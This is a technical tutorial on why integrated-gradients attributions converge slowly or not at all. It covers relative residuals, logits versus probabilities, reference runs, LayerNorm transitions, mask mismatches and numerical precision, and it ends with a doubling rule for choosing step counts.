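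Exact cancellation like this is contrived, but partial cancellation should be common in models with many features. If the errors in n features were independent, similar in size and centred on zero, the absolute value of their sum would typically be about 1/√n of the sum of their absolute values. For a photograph with 150,000 features, the residual would then be nearly 400 times smaller than the total absolute error. Real errors aren't independent, because every feature uses the same sample points, so the factor varies between models. Some estimators have a residual of zero by construction, so the check gives no information about their error.

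### The relative residual and small output differences

An absolute residual of 0.1 is negligible if the output changed by 50 but serious if it changed by 0.2. The relative residual accounts for this by dividing by the output change, and the 5% target of Sundararajan and colleagues applies to it. *GNN-VIEW* reports the same quantity as a "completeness gap". For the 50 weather predictions with the largest model errors, attributions computed with 4 steps accounted for a median of 96% of the output change, but the gap exceeded 5% for some predictions.

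The relative residual becomes unstable when the output difference is close to zero. Suppose the exact attributions of two features are 5.00 and −4.98, and the computed ones are 5.01 and −4.98. The residual is 0.01 and the output difference is 0.02, so the relative residual is 50%, although the only error is 0.2% of one feature's attribution. Such inputs are ordinary, and occur when strong evidence in both directions nearly balances.

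*Causal Integrated Gradients* avoids the per-input ratio for this reason. On synthetic data, it divides the sum of all absolute residuals by the sum of all absolute output differences. On its two biological datasets, where output differences near zero were more common, it reports only absolute residuals.

An absolute tolerance, by contrast, can allow a large relative error when the output difference is small. Achara and colleagues study an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 and set a tolerance of 0.01 for the typical residual. In their run with the realigned baseline, the output difference was only 0.00264, so attributions that added up to 0.012, more than four times the correct total, would have passed. The actual residual was 0.4% of the difference, but the tolerance alone couldn't have shown that the sum was accurate. The residual is easiest to judge when the output difference is reported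 with it.

Dividing δ by the sum of the absolute attributions gives a ratio of only 0.1% in the example with 5.00 and −4.98. Errors of opposite sign can still cancel, because the numerator is δ.

### Logits and probabilities

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Users can attribute either a logit or a probability, and the choice affects the scale of the residual and how hard the integral is to approximate.

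In a two-class classifier whose logit rises from 4 at the baseline to 8 at the input, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997. A residual of 0.01 is 0.25% of the change in the logit, but 57% of the change in the probability. A single absolute tolerance therefore won't work for both outputs.

For the same model, input, baseline and path, the integral can be much harder to approximate for the probability than for the logit. If the logit along the path is 200(α − 0.503), the probability is the steep sigmoid h(α). The logit has a constant slope, so its attributions add up to the output difference after a single step. For the probability, the right rule with 20 steps has a relative residual of 129%.

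Many publications don't state which output they use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between the two outputs. In its tests, methods based on integration did better on logits.

Logits have drawbacks as well. Adding the same quantity t(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier this way, which strongly distorted heatmaps based on logits but did not change those based on probabilities. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient method without a path integral, but the argument also applies to integrated gradients. The added term changes the sum of the attributions and the output difference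 by the same amount, so the residual does not reveal the distortion.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities over logits, arguing that treating logits as the intended output would be consistent only with a training loss written in terms of logits. With few exceptions, its Grad-CAM heatmaps for the logarithm of the probability looked no different from those for the probability itself.

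A residual can't be interpreted unless the author names the output being explained. Switching from probabilities to logits can reduce the relative residual without improving the explanation of the probabilities, so convergence can't be used to decide which output to explain.

### Comparison with a reference run

A reference run repeats the calculation with a much larger step count M. Comparing the two runs feature by feature can detect errors that cancel in the residual. In the three-feature example, comparison with a 100-step run would reveal the errors in the 20-step values.

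The difference between the two runs is e(m) − e(M), the error of the m-step run minus the error of the M-step reference. It approximates e(m) only if the reference is much more accurate. When the error is proportional to 1/m, the difference equals (1 − m/M) × e(m), which is 90% of e(m) if the reference has ten times as many steps and half of e(m) if it has twice as many.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* chose 128 steps for AlexNet after comparing attributions at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps with a 300-step reference. It plotted the mean absolute difference over the ImageNet validation images. If the error falls as 1/m, this difference is 57% of the true error at 128 steps and 15% at 256. It must be zero at 300 steps, even if 300 steps are too few. With a 3,000-step reference, the difference would have been 96% and 91% of the true error at the same two points. Because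 the plot shows an average, the difference could also stay small while a minority of images had large errors. The choice of 128 may well be adequate for AlexNet, but this plot is weak evidence for it.

The same paper also uses a reference with no integration error. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, its output scales in proportion to its input, so F(αx) = αF(x) for any α ≥ 0. With a baseline of zeros, the exact attribution is then xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ, which takes a single gradient to compute. On bias-free versions of three image classifiers, numerical integrated gradients differed from this exact value by an average of 1.2% for AlexNet, 0.4% for VGG16 and 0.0% for ResNet-50.

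The agreement is a good test of the code but weak evidence about the step count. In a bias-free network the gradient is the same at every point between zero and the input, so even one step is exact apart from rounding. The remaining differences probably come from rounding, which the measure enlarges by dividing each feature's difference by that feature's own attribution, which can be tiny. On the ordinary networks with biases, the single gradient differed from the numerical integral by 79%, 98% and 94%. One step of the right-endpoint rule is gradient times input, so these figures measure the error of a one-step calculation.

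*GNN-VIEW* used a 64-step run as its ground truth for a forecast of Hurricane Laura because the run's attributions accounted for 99.99% of the output change. With 4 steps, the attributions accounted for 99.4% of the change in temperature and 98.8% of the change in precipitation. The most important weather variables stayed in the same order, except that two adjacent variables swapped places. The 99.99% figure concerns only the total, so it wouldn't by itself justify the term "ground truth". *GNN-VIEW* provided better evidence by also comparing each run with one of twice as many steps, and found the maps and rankings stable from 4 steps upward.

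Two runs can also agree because they share an error. With the midpoint rule, the three-feature example gives (0.00, 0.00, 0.50) at 6 steps and (0.01, −0.01, 0.50) at 12. The relative distance between the runs is 0.03, their cosine similarity is above 0.999, the ranking is identical and both residuals are 0. But the exact attributions are (1, −1, 0.5). Both runs get the first two wrong because their points fall on either side of the narrow spike in the slope.

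A wrong baseline or target class also affects both runs equally, and changing the step count doesn't correct it. Seldon's incorrect trapezoid weights make a 50-step result 2% too low and a 100-step result 1% too low, so the two results differ by only half of the error in the 50-step run. A reference run is more informative if it uses a different integration rule and a step count that isn't a simple multiple of the first run's. Running the code on a linear model, where the exact attributions are known, catches mistakes in the weights.

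### Distance, cosine similarity and rankings

The relative distance responds to any change in the values, although the largest attributions dominate it. It is the right check before reporting that a feature contributed 0.3 to the output or averaging attributions over many inputs.

Cosine similarity does not change when every attribution is multiplied by the same positive factor. For F = h(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) at (1, 1), the exact attributions are 0.7 and 0.3, and the right rule with 20 steps returns 1.60 and 0.69. Both values are too large by a factor of 2.29, so the cosine similarity and the rank correlation are both 1. A heatmap that scales its colours to the largest value would look the same as the heatmap of the exact attributions. The residual of 1.29 reveals the error here, although the residual did not reveal it in the example with cancellation.

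Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between feature i's positions in the two rankings, and there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation depends on whether the ranking uses signed values or absolute sizes, because a strongly negative attribution ranks last by signed value but near the top by absolute size. It also gives every position equal weight. *GNN-VIEW* notes that most of its roughly 4.8 million input entries have attributions near zero, and that these would inflate Spearman's correlation "in a meaningless way". For maps, it instead uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the values after subtracting their averages. For the much shorter ranking of weather variables, it uses Kendall's correlation, which counts the pairs that both runs put in the same order.

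Top-k overlap compares only the features a reader is likely to see. An overlap of 0.8 for k = 20 means 16 features appear on both lists. Two random lists would share a fraction k/n on average, where n is the total number of features. This is negligible for an image but substantial for a table with 30 columns.

Feature rankings can stay the same despite considerable numerical error, because two neighbouring features change places only if the difference between their errors exceeds the gap between their exact attributions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* relies on this when it says that its residuals are unlikely to affect its results, which depend only on how the attributions rank the features. This is plausible, but the residual can't confirm it, as the 25-step row of the table shows. Comparing the rankings at two step counts would test the claim directly.

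*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which learns curved paths from data, addresses the two questions separately. It reports the mean absolute residual at several step counts, and uses rank correlation to test whether independently trained paths rank the features in the same order.

### Stable rankings with inaccurate values

In *XU-RS* (September 2026), Achara and colleagues applied ranking, distance and residual checks to the same attributions. They repeated the calculation for each of four synthetic medical questions with different sample counts and random seeds. They used expected gradients, so the budget is the number of random samples rather than the number of steps.

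They did this with three kinds of baseline: prompts from the training data, the same question without its decisive test result, and an embedding of zeros. The table gives medians over the four questions, and its last row gives the tolerances that Achara and colleagues had set.

| Baseline | Rank correlation | Relative distance | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.065 |
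| Same question without the test result | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Zero embedding | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.643 |
| Tolerance | at least 0.95 | at most 0.10 | at most 0.01 |

All three baselines pass the ranking check comfortably but fail the residual check. The zero embedding is the clearest case. Its attributions missed the output difference by 0.643, on an uncertainty score that can only lie between 0 and 1, even though the order of the words hardly changed between runs. Someone who checked only the rankings would have concluded that these attributions had converged.

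Part of the explanation is that the ranking and the residual used different numbers. Each coordinate of a word's embedding has its own signed attribution. To rank the words, Achara and colleagues took the Euclidean length of the vector of each word's attributions, which discards the signs. For the residual, they added up all the signed values. An error that changes the signed total substantially can therefore leave the lengths in nearly the same order.

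The baseline without the test result also passed the distance check and failed only on the residual. This can happen because small errors of the same sign add up faster in a sum than in a Euclidean length. If each of 10,000 coordinates is off by 0.00001, the length of the error is 0.001, but the sum is off by 0.1. In general |δ| ≤ √n × ‖e‖, so when n is large, the residual can be much larger than the distance.

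The perfect rank correlation for this baseline may also make the method look better than it is. Words whose embeddings are identical in the prompt and the baseline receive an attribution of exactly zero in every run, so they always tie with one another. In later checks with this baseline, Achara and colleagues compared rankings only over the nine positions that differed.

Those later checks replaced random sampling with ordinary integrated gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, using a dense set of points on each path. The tolerances now also covered agreement between two runs at different resolutions, which needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 and a relative distance of at most 0.10. With the test result removed from the baseline, all four questions passed, and the largest residual was 0.000011. In the calculation with 128 training prompts, which covered one question, the mean residual per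 path was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025, within their limits of 0.01 and 0.05. Achara and colleagues describe these limits as working choices for their study, not guarantees of quality.

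## Why some inputs converge slowly or not at all

A large residual at a single step count is not enough to decide what to do next. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the download page for Captum, gives the usual advice, which is to try more steps. This works when the error comes from replacing the integral with a sum. It fails when the function jumps somewhere on the path, or when the code integrates one function and takes the output difference from another. Rounding aside, the residual at step count m has two parts:

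δ(m) = q(m) + c

Here q(m) is the quadrature error, which shrinks to zero as m grows, and c is a constant independent of m. Inputs with a large q converge slowly, and those with a nonzero c never converge.

### Narrow transitions and saturated outputs

As a photograph fades in from the baseline, the output of many image classifiers rises and then stays nearly flat for a long stretch. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) plots Inception-v3's logit for the class "harvester", starting from a grey baseline. Nearly all of the rise happened before α = 0.33. Across 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the logit first reached 90% of its total change at an average α of 0.28 for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19.

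A plateau alone adds little to the residual because the output's slope there is close to zero. It mostly wastes steps. With 50 evenly spaced points on Inception-v3, about 14 fall in the part of the path where 90% of the change occurs. If the output rises smoothly across that part, the plateau increases the number of steps needed by a factor of three or four. Convergence becomes very slow when the rise is much narrower, as with the steep sigmoid in the earlier examples, where most of the rise occurred within 2% of the path.

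Explaining a probability instead of a logit can narrow the transition. If the other classes' logits stay fixed, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its logit. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. So if the logit climbs steadily over a wide range, the probability changes mainly in one short stretch of the path.

The plateau matters more for individual features. Positive and negative contributions cancel there, so the logit hardly changes even though the gradients of single pixels can be large. Miglani and colleagues split each attribution into the part accumulated over the first 90% of the output change and the part accumulated over the last 10%. On Inception-v3, the Euclidean length of the later part was on average 2.5 times that of the earlier part. The cosine similarity between the two parts was only 0.26, while the similarity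 between the later part and the full attributions was 0.88.

Most of a heatmap can come from a stretch of the path that barely affects the residual. If the sample points cover this stretch poorly, the heatmap can be wrong even when the residual is small. Miglani and colleagues describe the later part of the path as noisier than the earlier part. They used the right Riemann rule with 200 steps throughout, so some of that noise may be numerical error that more steps would remove.

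### Gradients that fluctuate along the path

Fluctuating gradients can cause large errors even when a graph of the output looks harmless. Consider

g(α) = α + sin(100πα)/(50π)

This output stays within 0.0064 of a straight line, but its slope is 1 + 2cos(100πα), which oscillates between −1 and 3 fifty times. The exact area under the slope is 1. With 25 or 50 steps, every point of the right rule falls on a peak of the slope, so the sum is 3. With 51 steps, the sum is exactly 1.

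Someone who doubled m from 25 to 50 would see the residual stay at exactly 2 and might wrongly conclude that more steps can't help. Trying a step count that isn't a multiple of the first avoids this mistake.

Gradients in real networks don't repeat so regularly. Their fluctuations usually make the residual fall unevenly, with occasional increases and changes of sign. One simple check is to print the slope at consecutive sample points. If neighbouring values are unrelated, the points are too far apart to follow the curve, whatever the residual is.

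### Normalisation layers with a zero baseline

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers, contain normalisation layers that rescale the numbers passing through them. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, show that one common type, LayerNorm, is especially awkward for integrated gradients. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of its input and divides by the standard deviation σ, with a small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

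LN(x) = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

Multiplying every entry of x by the same positive number multiplies x − μ and σ by that number too, so the output hardly changes. The output starts to shrink towards zero only when σ falls to about √ε. A straight path from a zero baseline only scales the input, so nearly all of the change happens right next to the baseline.

The derivative makes this exact. Let y = x − μ. At position α the input to the layer is αx, which has mean αμ and standard deviation ασ, so the output is αy/R with R = √(α²σ² + ε). Differentiating with respect to α gives

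y/R − α²σ²y/R³ = y(R² − α²σ²)/R³ = yε/R³

At the input, where α = 1, the directional derivative along x is yε/r³, with r = √(σ² + ε). As ε goes to zero, the derivative goes to zero there and at every other fixed α > 0, but at α = 0 it is y/√ε, which grows without limit.

As ε shrinks with the sample points held fixed, the sum tends to zero if the points exclude α = 0 and grows without limit if they include it with a positive weight. The correct total approaches y/σ. *LibraGrad* states in Proposition 5 that a fixed-step approximation can't avoid this instability. This applies only when the steps are fixed, because for any given positive ε the output is smooth and enough steps will integrate it accurately.

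To see the size of the effect, take σ = 1, y = 1 and ε = 0.00001. The output along the path is

g(α) = α/√(α² + ε)

The output reaches half of its final value at α = 0.0018 and 95% at α = 0.0096. Its slope falls from 316 at α = 0 to 1.2 at α = 0.02. The table shows the percentage of the output change that each rule recovers with 50 points; the correct answer is 100%.

| Rule | Share of the output change recovered |
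|---|---|
| Right | 2.9% |
| Left | 635% |
| Midpoint | 18% |
| Trapezoid | 325% |
| Gauss–Legendre | 99.6% |

The right rule takes its first gradient at α = 0.02, after the transition is over. The left rule takes its first at α = 0 and applies the slope there, 316, to a strip 0.02 wide, which alone contributes 6.32. The trapezoid rule uses 50 points that include both ends of the path, so they are 1/49 apart. It gives the slope at α = 0 a weight of 1/98, which accounts for 3.23 of its total of 3.25.

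Gauss–Legendre works because its points are closer together near the ends of the path. The first three are at 0.0006, 0.0030 and 0.0073, all inside the transition.

More steps help the other rules, but some need a great many. The right rule recovers 11% with 100 steps and needs about 3,200 to come within 5%. The trapezoid rule needs only about 240. The slope is flat at both ends of the path, so this rule's error falls very quickly once the points are close enough together to resolve the transition.

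Whether Gauss–Legendre succeeds also depends on ε. With ε = 10⁻¹², the transition is about 0.000001 wide, and even the first of 50 Gauss–Legendre points lies far beyond it. The rule then recovers less than 0.001% of the change, while the left rule returns 20,000 times the correct value. Within the usual range of step counts, adding steps makes no visible difference to the right rule or Gauss–Legendre. The error is part of q(m), but in practice it looks just like a constant c.

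### How far this applies to whole transformers

Mehri and colleagues also measured the completeness error of integrated gradients on seven vision transformers, using 50 steps, a zero baseline and 100 ImageNet images. The average error ranged from 4.0 for FlexiViT-L to 8.5 for ViT-L. They attribute these errors to numerical instability, and the analysis of LayerNorm would predict errors of this kind. But the errors are absolute, so they can't be read as percentages without the output differences. They also tested only one step count, so the results can't distinguish slow convergence from an error that stays constant as steps are added. They used Riemann sums, so the results don't carry over to Gauss–Legendre.

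An ablation gives some further support. On the transformer EVA2-S, leaving LayerNorm's gradients uncorrected hurt the deletion scores of *LibraGrad*'s own method more than omitting any other single correction. But that method takes gradients only at the input, so the ablation doesn't measure how much LayerNorm contributes to the error of a path integral.

The effect is probably milder in a whole network than in the isolated layer. A standard vision transformer adds position embeddings and biases to the image features before the first normalisation layer, so a zero image doesn't give that layer a zero input. Suppose the added vector has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is uncorrelated with image features whose standard deviation is 1. The variance along the path is then α² + 0.01 instead of α². This makes the transition about 0.1 wide, roughly 30 times wider than in the example, which is wide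 enough for fifty evenly spaced points to resolve.

The width of the transition also depends on the scale of the input. It is about √ε/σ, so the transition takes up ten times as much of the path for an input with σ = 0.1 as for one with σ = 1. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, bring in the unnormalised vector αx, so part of the network's output can keep changing until α = 1.

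The isolated layer better represents language models that pass token embeddings straight into a normalisation layer, when the baseline is zero embeddings. SmolLM3, which Achara and colleagues used in their synthetic tests, has this structure. The zero embedding had by far the largest residual of their three baselines, possibly because random positions on the path would seldom land in a very narrow transition. However, they didn't test the normalisation layers separately, and zero embeddings are unusual inputs that could cause problems elsewhere in the network.

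A user can check where along the path the model's output changes by evaluating it at α = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. If most of the change happens by α = 0.01, an evenly spaced rule with 50 or 100 points will be inaccurate.

### Jumps in the function

Completeness requires a continuous function. At a jump, the output changes but the gradients on either side don't reflect the change. If the jumps on the path add up to J, the integral of the slope along the path is F(x) − F(x′) − J, and the residual approaches −J as the number of steps increases.

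If a credit model adds 0.2 to a risk score as soon as a customer's debt passes a threshold, and the score rises by 0.5 between baseline and input, the attributions add up to about 0.3 at any large step count, leaving a residual of −0.2. Miglani and colleagues mention a 2019 extension of the method, Generalized Integrated Gradients, that covers certain discontinuous functions in fields such as financial services.

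In neural networks, jumps can come from rounding, hard thresholds, or code that picks the top-scoring item and then returns something other than its score. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* explains the highest score that a question-answering model gives to any starting position for the answer. The winning position may change along the path, but the two scores are equal when it does, so the output has a kink but no jump. If the code instead returned some other number stored for the winning position, the output would jump whenever the winner changed.

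Achara and colleagues avoid a jump of this sort by scoring the uncertainty of a single answer option throughout. They use the option the model chose for the original prompt, even if the model would choose a different one elsewhere on the path. The score switches formulas when an internal total s passes 1. It is u + 1 − s when s is below 1 and u/s when s is above 1, where u is the part of the total that counts towards the chosen answer's uncertainty. Both formulas give u at s = 1, so this switch also produces only a kink.

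A very steep rise can look like a jump, but a bisection search can tell them apart. The search starts with the two neighbouring sample points that have the largest output change between them, evaluates the output halfway, keeps the half with the larger change, and repeats. As the interval narrows, the change eventually shrinks if the rise is only steep, but across a jump it stays the same size until the points are too close for the computer to distinguish. The search needs only model outputs, so it takes far less compute than adding thousands of gradient evaluations.

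### Detached and replaced gradients

Automatic differentiation normally returns the gradient of the function that the network computes, but programmers can override it. For example, PyTorch's `detach` passes a value forward unchanged and sets its gradient to zero. If F(x) = x × x and the second factor is detached, the output is still x², but the software returns a gradient of x instead of 2x. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, the output changes by 1, but the attribution approaches ½ as the number of steps grows. The residual therefore approaches −½ instead of 0.

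Some attribution methods deliberately alter gradients, and an alteration that makes a single-gradient method complete can make integrated gradients incomplete. *LibraGrad* treats LayerNorm's denominator as a constant during differentiation, so the altered gradient of α/√(α² + ε) is 1/√(α² + ε). At the input, α = 1, multiplying this gradient by α gives exactly the correct output. Integrating it from α = 0 to α = 1 with ε = 0.00001 gives 6.45, although the correct output is about 1.

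Real code can have such errors by accident. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the biological sequence model library tangermeme, gives an example with DeepLIFT/SHAP, a related method that has no integration steps. At each nonlinear layer, the method replaces the gradient with the change in the layer's output divided by the change in its input. The software uses a list to identify nonlinear layers and treats any layer not on it as linear.

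The tutorial explains a model that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. With one custom layer missing from the list, the residuals for 20 reference sequences ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. The method had no step count to raise, but registering the layer corrected the gradient rule and reduced the residuals to about 10⁻⁷.

The same tutorial includes a false alarm. On another output of that model, tangermeme and Captum returned identical attributions, but Captum reported residuals between 2.3 and 3.8 in magnitude because it had applied a custom function to the attributions before computing the residuals. Without this function, the residuals dropped to about 10⁻⁷. Any rescaling, averaging or masking of attributions can have this effect, so the residual should be computed from the raw attributions.

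A direct test for a wrong gradient is to compare the slope from automatic differentiation with the finite-difference estimate [g(α + h) − g(α − h)]/(2h), for small h, at several points on the path. The two should agree closely where g is smooth.

### Low numerical precision

Rounding limits how small a residual can get, and in 16-bit arithmetic extra steps can increase the error. Suppose code adds up 1,000 equal contributions of 0.001 one at a time and stores the running total in BF16. The correct total is 1, but the stored total stops growing at 0.5 because adding 0.001 to 0.5 rounds back to 0.5. With 10,000 contributions of 0.0001, it stops growing at 0.031.

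Built-in summation routines often keep a more precise running total, but a hand-written loop over batches may not. Achara and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B in BF16 but used 32-bit numbers to average its attributions over three collections of reference prompts.

Rounding can also make different positions on the path identical. If the code stores α in BF16 and uses 1,000 evenly spaced points, those near the end of the path round to the same number in groups of about four. The model then computes the same gradient several times and skips the positions between the rounded values.

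FP16 has finer spacing than BF16 but a much smaller range, with a largest finite value of 65,504. In one of Achara and colleagues' Llama calculations, FP16 produced infinite or undefined values, whereas BF16 produced finite ones. An undefined residual is therefore a reason to change the number format before considering the step count. Repeating a calculation at the same points in 32-bit arithmetic shows how much of its error comes from rounding.

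### Endpoint mismatch

Endpoint mismatch occurs when the function at the end of the path differs from the one used to compute the output difference. Language models are prone to it because they take other inputs besides the token embeddings. They usually receive an attention mask, which marks the positions to ignore, and sometimes position numbers or labels for different parts of the text. The path may change only the embeddings.

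Suppose a model outputs 0.70 for a prompt and 0.10 for a reference text with its own mask. With the prompt's mask, the same reference embeddings give 0.30. If the path keeps the prompt's mask throughout, the sum of the attributions converges to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If the residual is calculated using the reference's own mask, the output difference is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so the residual settles at 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 even though the integration is accurate.

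In Captum's source code, attributing to a layer replaces the layer's values with points on the path and runs the rest of the model with the original input's other arguments. To compute the residual, Captum evaluates the model on the input and the baseline separately, each with the arguments the user supplied for it. If the user includes a mask among the inputs and a different mask among the baselines, the two calculations give different results at the baseline.

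Captum's BERT tutorial avoids the problem by passing the mask as an additional argument, so the code uses the same mask at every point on the path. Token labels and position numbers can safely differ between input and baseline if their embedding layers are also being explained, because their embeddings then change along the path too. The tutorial's second example does this.

### A residual that depended on direction

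A Captum user reported that integrated gradients did not converge for DistilBERT, a small language model, with a reference made up of start, end and padding tokens. The residual was 0.387 with 300 steps and did not change with 900. The calculation converged when the user swapped the input and the reference.

If both runs used Captum's default method, Gauss–Legendre, too few steps alone can't explain why the residuals differ in size. The method's points and weights are symmetric about the middle of the path, so the reversed run uses the same ones. If the model computed the same function in both runs, reversing the path would only change the sign of each attribution, and the residuals would be equal in size. Since they weren't, something besides the direction must have differed between the runs.

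The user's code passed separate attention masks with the input and the reference. According to Captum's source code, the forward path uses the input's mask, and the reversed path uses the reference's. If the masks differ, the forward residual converges to the reference's output under its own mask minus the reference's output under the input's mask. The reversed residual converges to the input's output under its own mask minus the input's output under the reference's mask. These two constants need not be equal, so mismatched masks can explain both why the residual levels off at a fixed value and why that value depends on the path's direction.

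This explanation is an unconfirmed inference from the code, and it has a weak point. The reversed run can converge only if the model's output for the input is nearly the same under both masks. That would be surprising if the reference's mask hid all the padding positions, because that mask would also hide most of the input's words on the reversed path. A rerun with one shared mask would settle whether the masks caused the forward residual, which would disappear if they did.

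### References that change during preparation

A shared mask removes the mismatch from the residual, but it may also change what the attributions explain. Achara and colleagues measured this change for all four of their synthetic prompt pairs, using the prompt without the test result as the baseline. Aligning the baseline could mean omitting, repeating or padding tokens, and the prepared baseline also used the other prompt's mask and positions. The table compares the change in the uncertainty score before and after this preparation. Pair 1 is the case described earlier.

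| Pair | Change, prompts processed normally | Change, prepared baseline | Shift | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.479 | +0.003 | 0.481 | 0.000011 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 | 0.374 | 0.0000005 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 | 0.203 | 0.000007 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 | 0.537 | 0.000007 |

Preparing the baseline shifted the output difference by 0.20 to 0.54, on a score from 0 to 1. About two-thirds of the original difference remained in the third pair and 13% in the fourth, while in the first the sign reversed. The residuals stayed near 0.00001 or below because Achara and colleagues calculated the output difference from the prepared baseline, where the path also started.

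If the output difference had been computed with the normally processed prompt, the residuals would have been almost exactly the shifts in the table, and more steps wouldn't have reduced them. Depending on which baseline output the code subtracts, the same discrepancy can therefore leave a residual that never shrinks or not affect the residual at all. Comparing the model's outputs for the reference as ordinary text and in its prepared form reveals the shift without computing gradients. Four synthetic pairs and one model are too few to establish how common large shifts are.

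### Telling the causes apart

Once the points are close enough to follow the output, two runs give a rough estimate of the constant part of the residual. If the quadrature error is proportional to 1/m, then

c ≈ 2δ(2m) − δ(m)

Let c be the part of the residual that more steps would not remove. If the residual is 0.40 at 100 steps and 0.20 at 200, c ≈ 0, so more steps should bring the residual close to zero. If it is 0.45 and 0.42 at the same step counts, c ≈ 0.39, so more steps would reduce it only slightly.

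The estimate is unreliable if the points still miss a narrow transition. In the LayerNorm example, the right rule has residuals of −0.97 at 50 steps and −0.89 at 100, which gives c ≈ −0.82 although the true constant is zero. Plotting the output at many positions along the path guards against this mistake, as long as some are very close to the baseline.

| Residual as m grows | Likely causes | Next test |
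|---|---|---|
| Roughly halves, or falls faster, with each doubling | Ordinary quadrature error | Add steps until it is within tolerance |
| Changes size or sign irregularly, then falls | Narrow transition or fluctuating gradients | Plot the output and its slope on a fine grid; try step counts that aren't multiples of each other |
| Right rule recovers almost nothing, left rule far too much | Change concentrated next to the baseline, often from a normalisation layer | Evaluate the output at α = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 |
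| Settles at a nonzero value, and the output has a sudden step | Jump, or a rise too steep for the current spacing | Halve the interval around the step repeatedly |
| Settles at a nonzero value, and the output is continuous | Detached or replaced gradient; attributions altered before the residual was computed | Compare gradients with small output differences; recompute the residual from raw attributions |
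| Settles at a nonzero value, and the gradients are correct | Endpoint mismatch | Compare the outputs at α = 0 and α = 1 with the two outputs used in the residual; check masks, positions and target class |
| Differs in size when input and baseline are swapped, with a symmetric rule | The two directions use different functions | Share all other arguments between the endpoints and rerun |
| Stops falling at a low level, or starts to grow | Rounding | Repeat in 32-bit arithmetic with the same points |
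| Infinite or undefined | Overflow, often in FP16 | Switch to BF16 or 32-bit arithmetic |
| Small at every m | Convergence, cancelling errors, or a baseline altered during preparation | Compare individual attributions with a reference run; evaluate the baseline before and after preparation |

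## Choosing and adjusting the number of steps

No single number of steps, m, suits every model, and published choices range from 4 to 1,000 or more. If the residual keeps shrinking as m grows, a practical alternative to using a fixed number is to keep doubling m until the results stop changing.

### A stopping rule

1. Fix the output to explain, the baseline and the number format, and compute the output difference F(x) − F(x′).
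2. Choose a tolerance for the residual, a tolerance for the change in the attributions, and a cap on m.
3. Compute the attributions with a modest m, such as 32, and again with 2m.
4. Accept the 2m result if its residual and its distance from the m-step result are both within tolerance.
5. Otherwise, double m and test again. At the cap, stop, record the last residual and the last change, and mark the input as not converged.

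For the residual, a tolerance with an absolute and a relative part works for both large and small output differences:

|δ| ≤ a + r |F(x) − F(x′)|

With a = 0.001 and r = 0.05, a probability that changes by 0.5 may have a residual of up to 0.026, and one that changes by 0.02 may have a residual of up to 0.002. The constant a keeps the tolerance from becoming too small to meet when the output hardly changes.

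The second test compares the attributions themselves, so it catches errors that cancel in the residual. If the error falls as 1/m, the distance between the two runs' attributions equals the error remaining in the run with more steps. If the error falls as 1/m², the distance is three times that remaining error, so the test is stricter than necessary.

The function h(x₁) − h(x₂) + x₃/2 shows why the rule needs both tests. Its exact attributions are 1, −1 and 0.5. The table starts at 25 steps and uses right-endpoint sums.

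| Steps | Computed attributions | Relative residual | Relative distance from previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33, −0.33, 0.50 | 0% | – |
| 50 | 1.08, −1.08, 0.50 | 0% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.00, −1.00, 0.50 | 0% | 0.08 |
| 200 | 1.00, −1.00, 0.50 | 0% | below 0.001 |

Someone who checked only the residual would stop at 25 steps. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the distance, the rule stops at 200. The 100-step run was already accurate, but confirming that requires the 200-step run.

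Separate runs at 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps take 375 gradient evaluations. With the right rule, 200 are enough, because the points of each run are also points of the next. If B(m) stands for the attributions computed from the m new points alone, then

Â(2m) = ½ Â(m) + ½ B(m)

The left rule has the same property, and so does the trapezoid rule when the number of points goes from m to 2m − 1. Gauss–Legendre runs share almost no points, so the whole sequence requires nearly twice as many gradient evaluations as its last run.

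Two runs can share an error, so it is safer to require two successive doublings to pass, or to finish with a step count that isn't a multiple of the others. If the attributions have settled but the residual stays large, the cause is probably one of the errors that persist at any m, and raising the cap won't help.

### Tolerances that fit the use

The tolerances should depend on how the attributions will be used. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses integrated gradients to help detect news texts that an attacker has reworded to fool the language model RoBERTa. Between 10 and 100 steps, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.803 to 0.839, with the largest gains between 25 and 50 steps. A separate score for how well the attributions identified the altered words rose only from 0.644 to 0.645 after 25 steps. For someone who only wanted to find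 those words, 25 steps would therefore have been enough. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised the time per text from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds.

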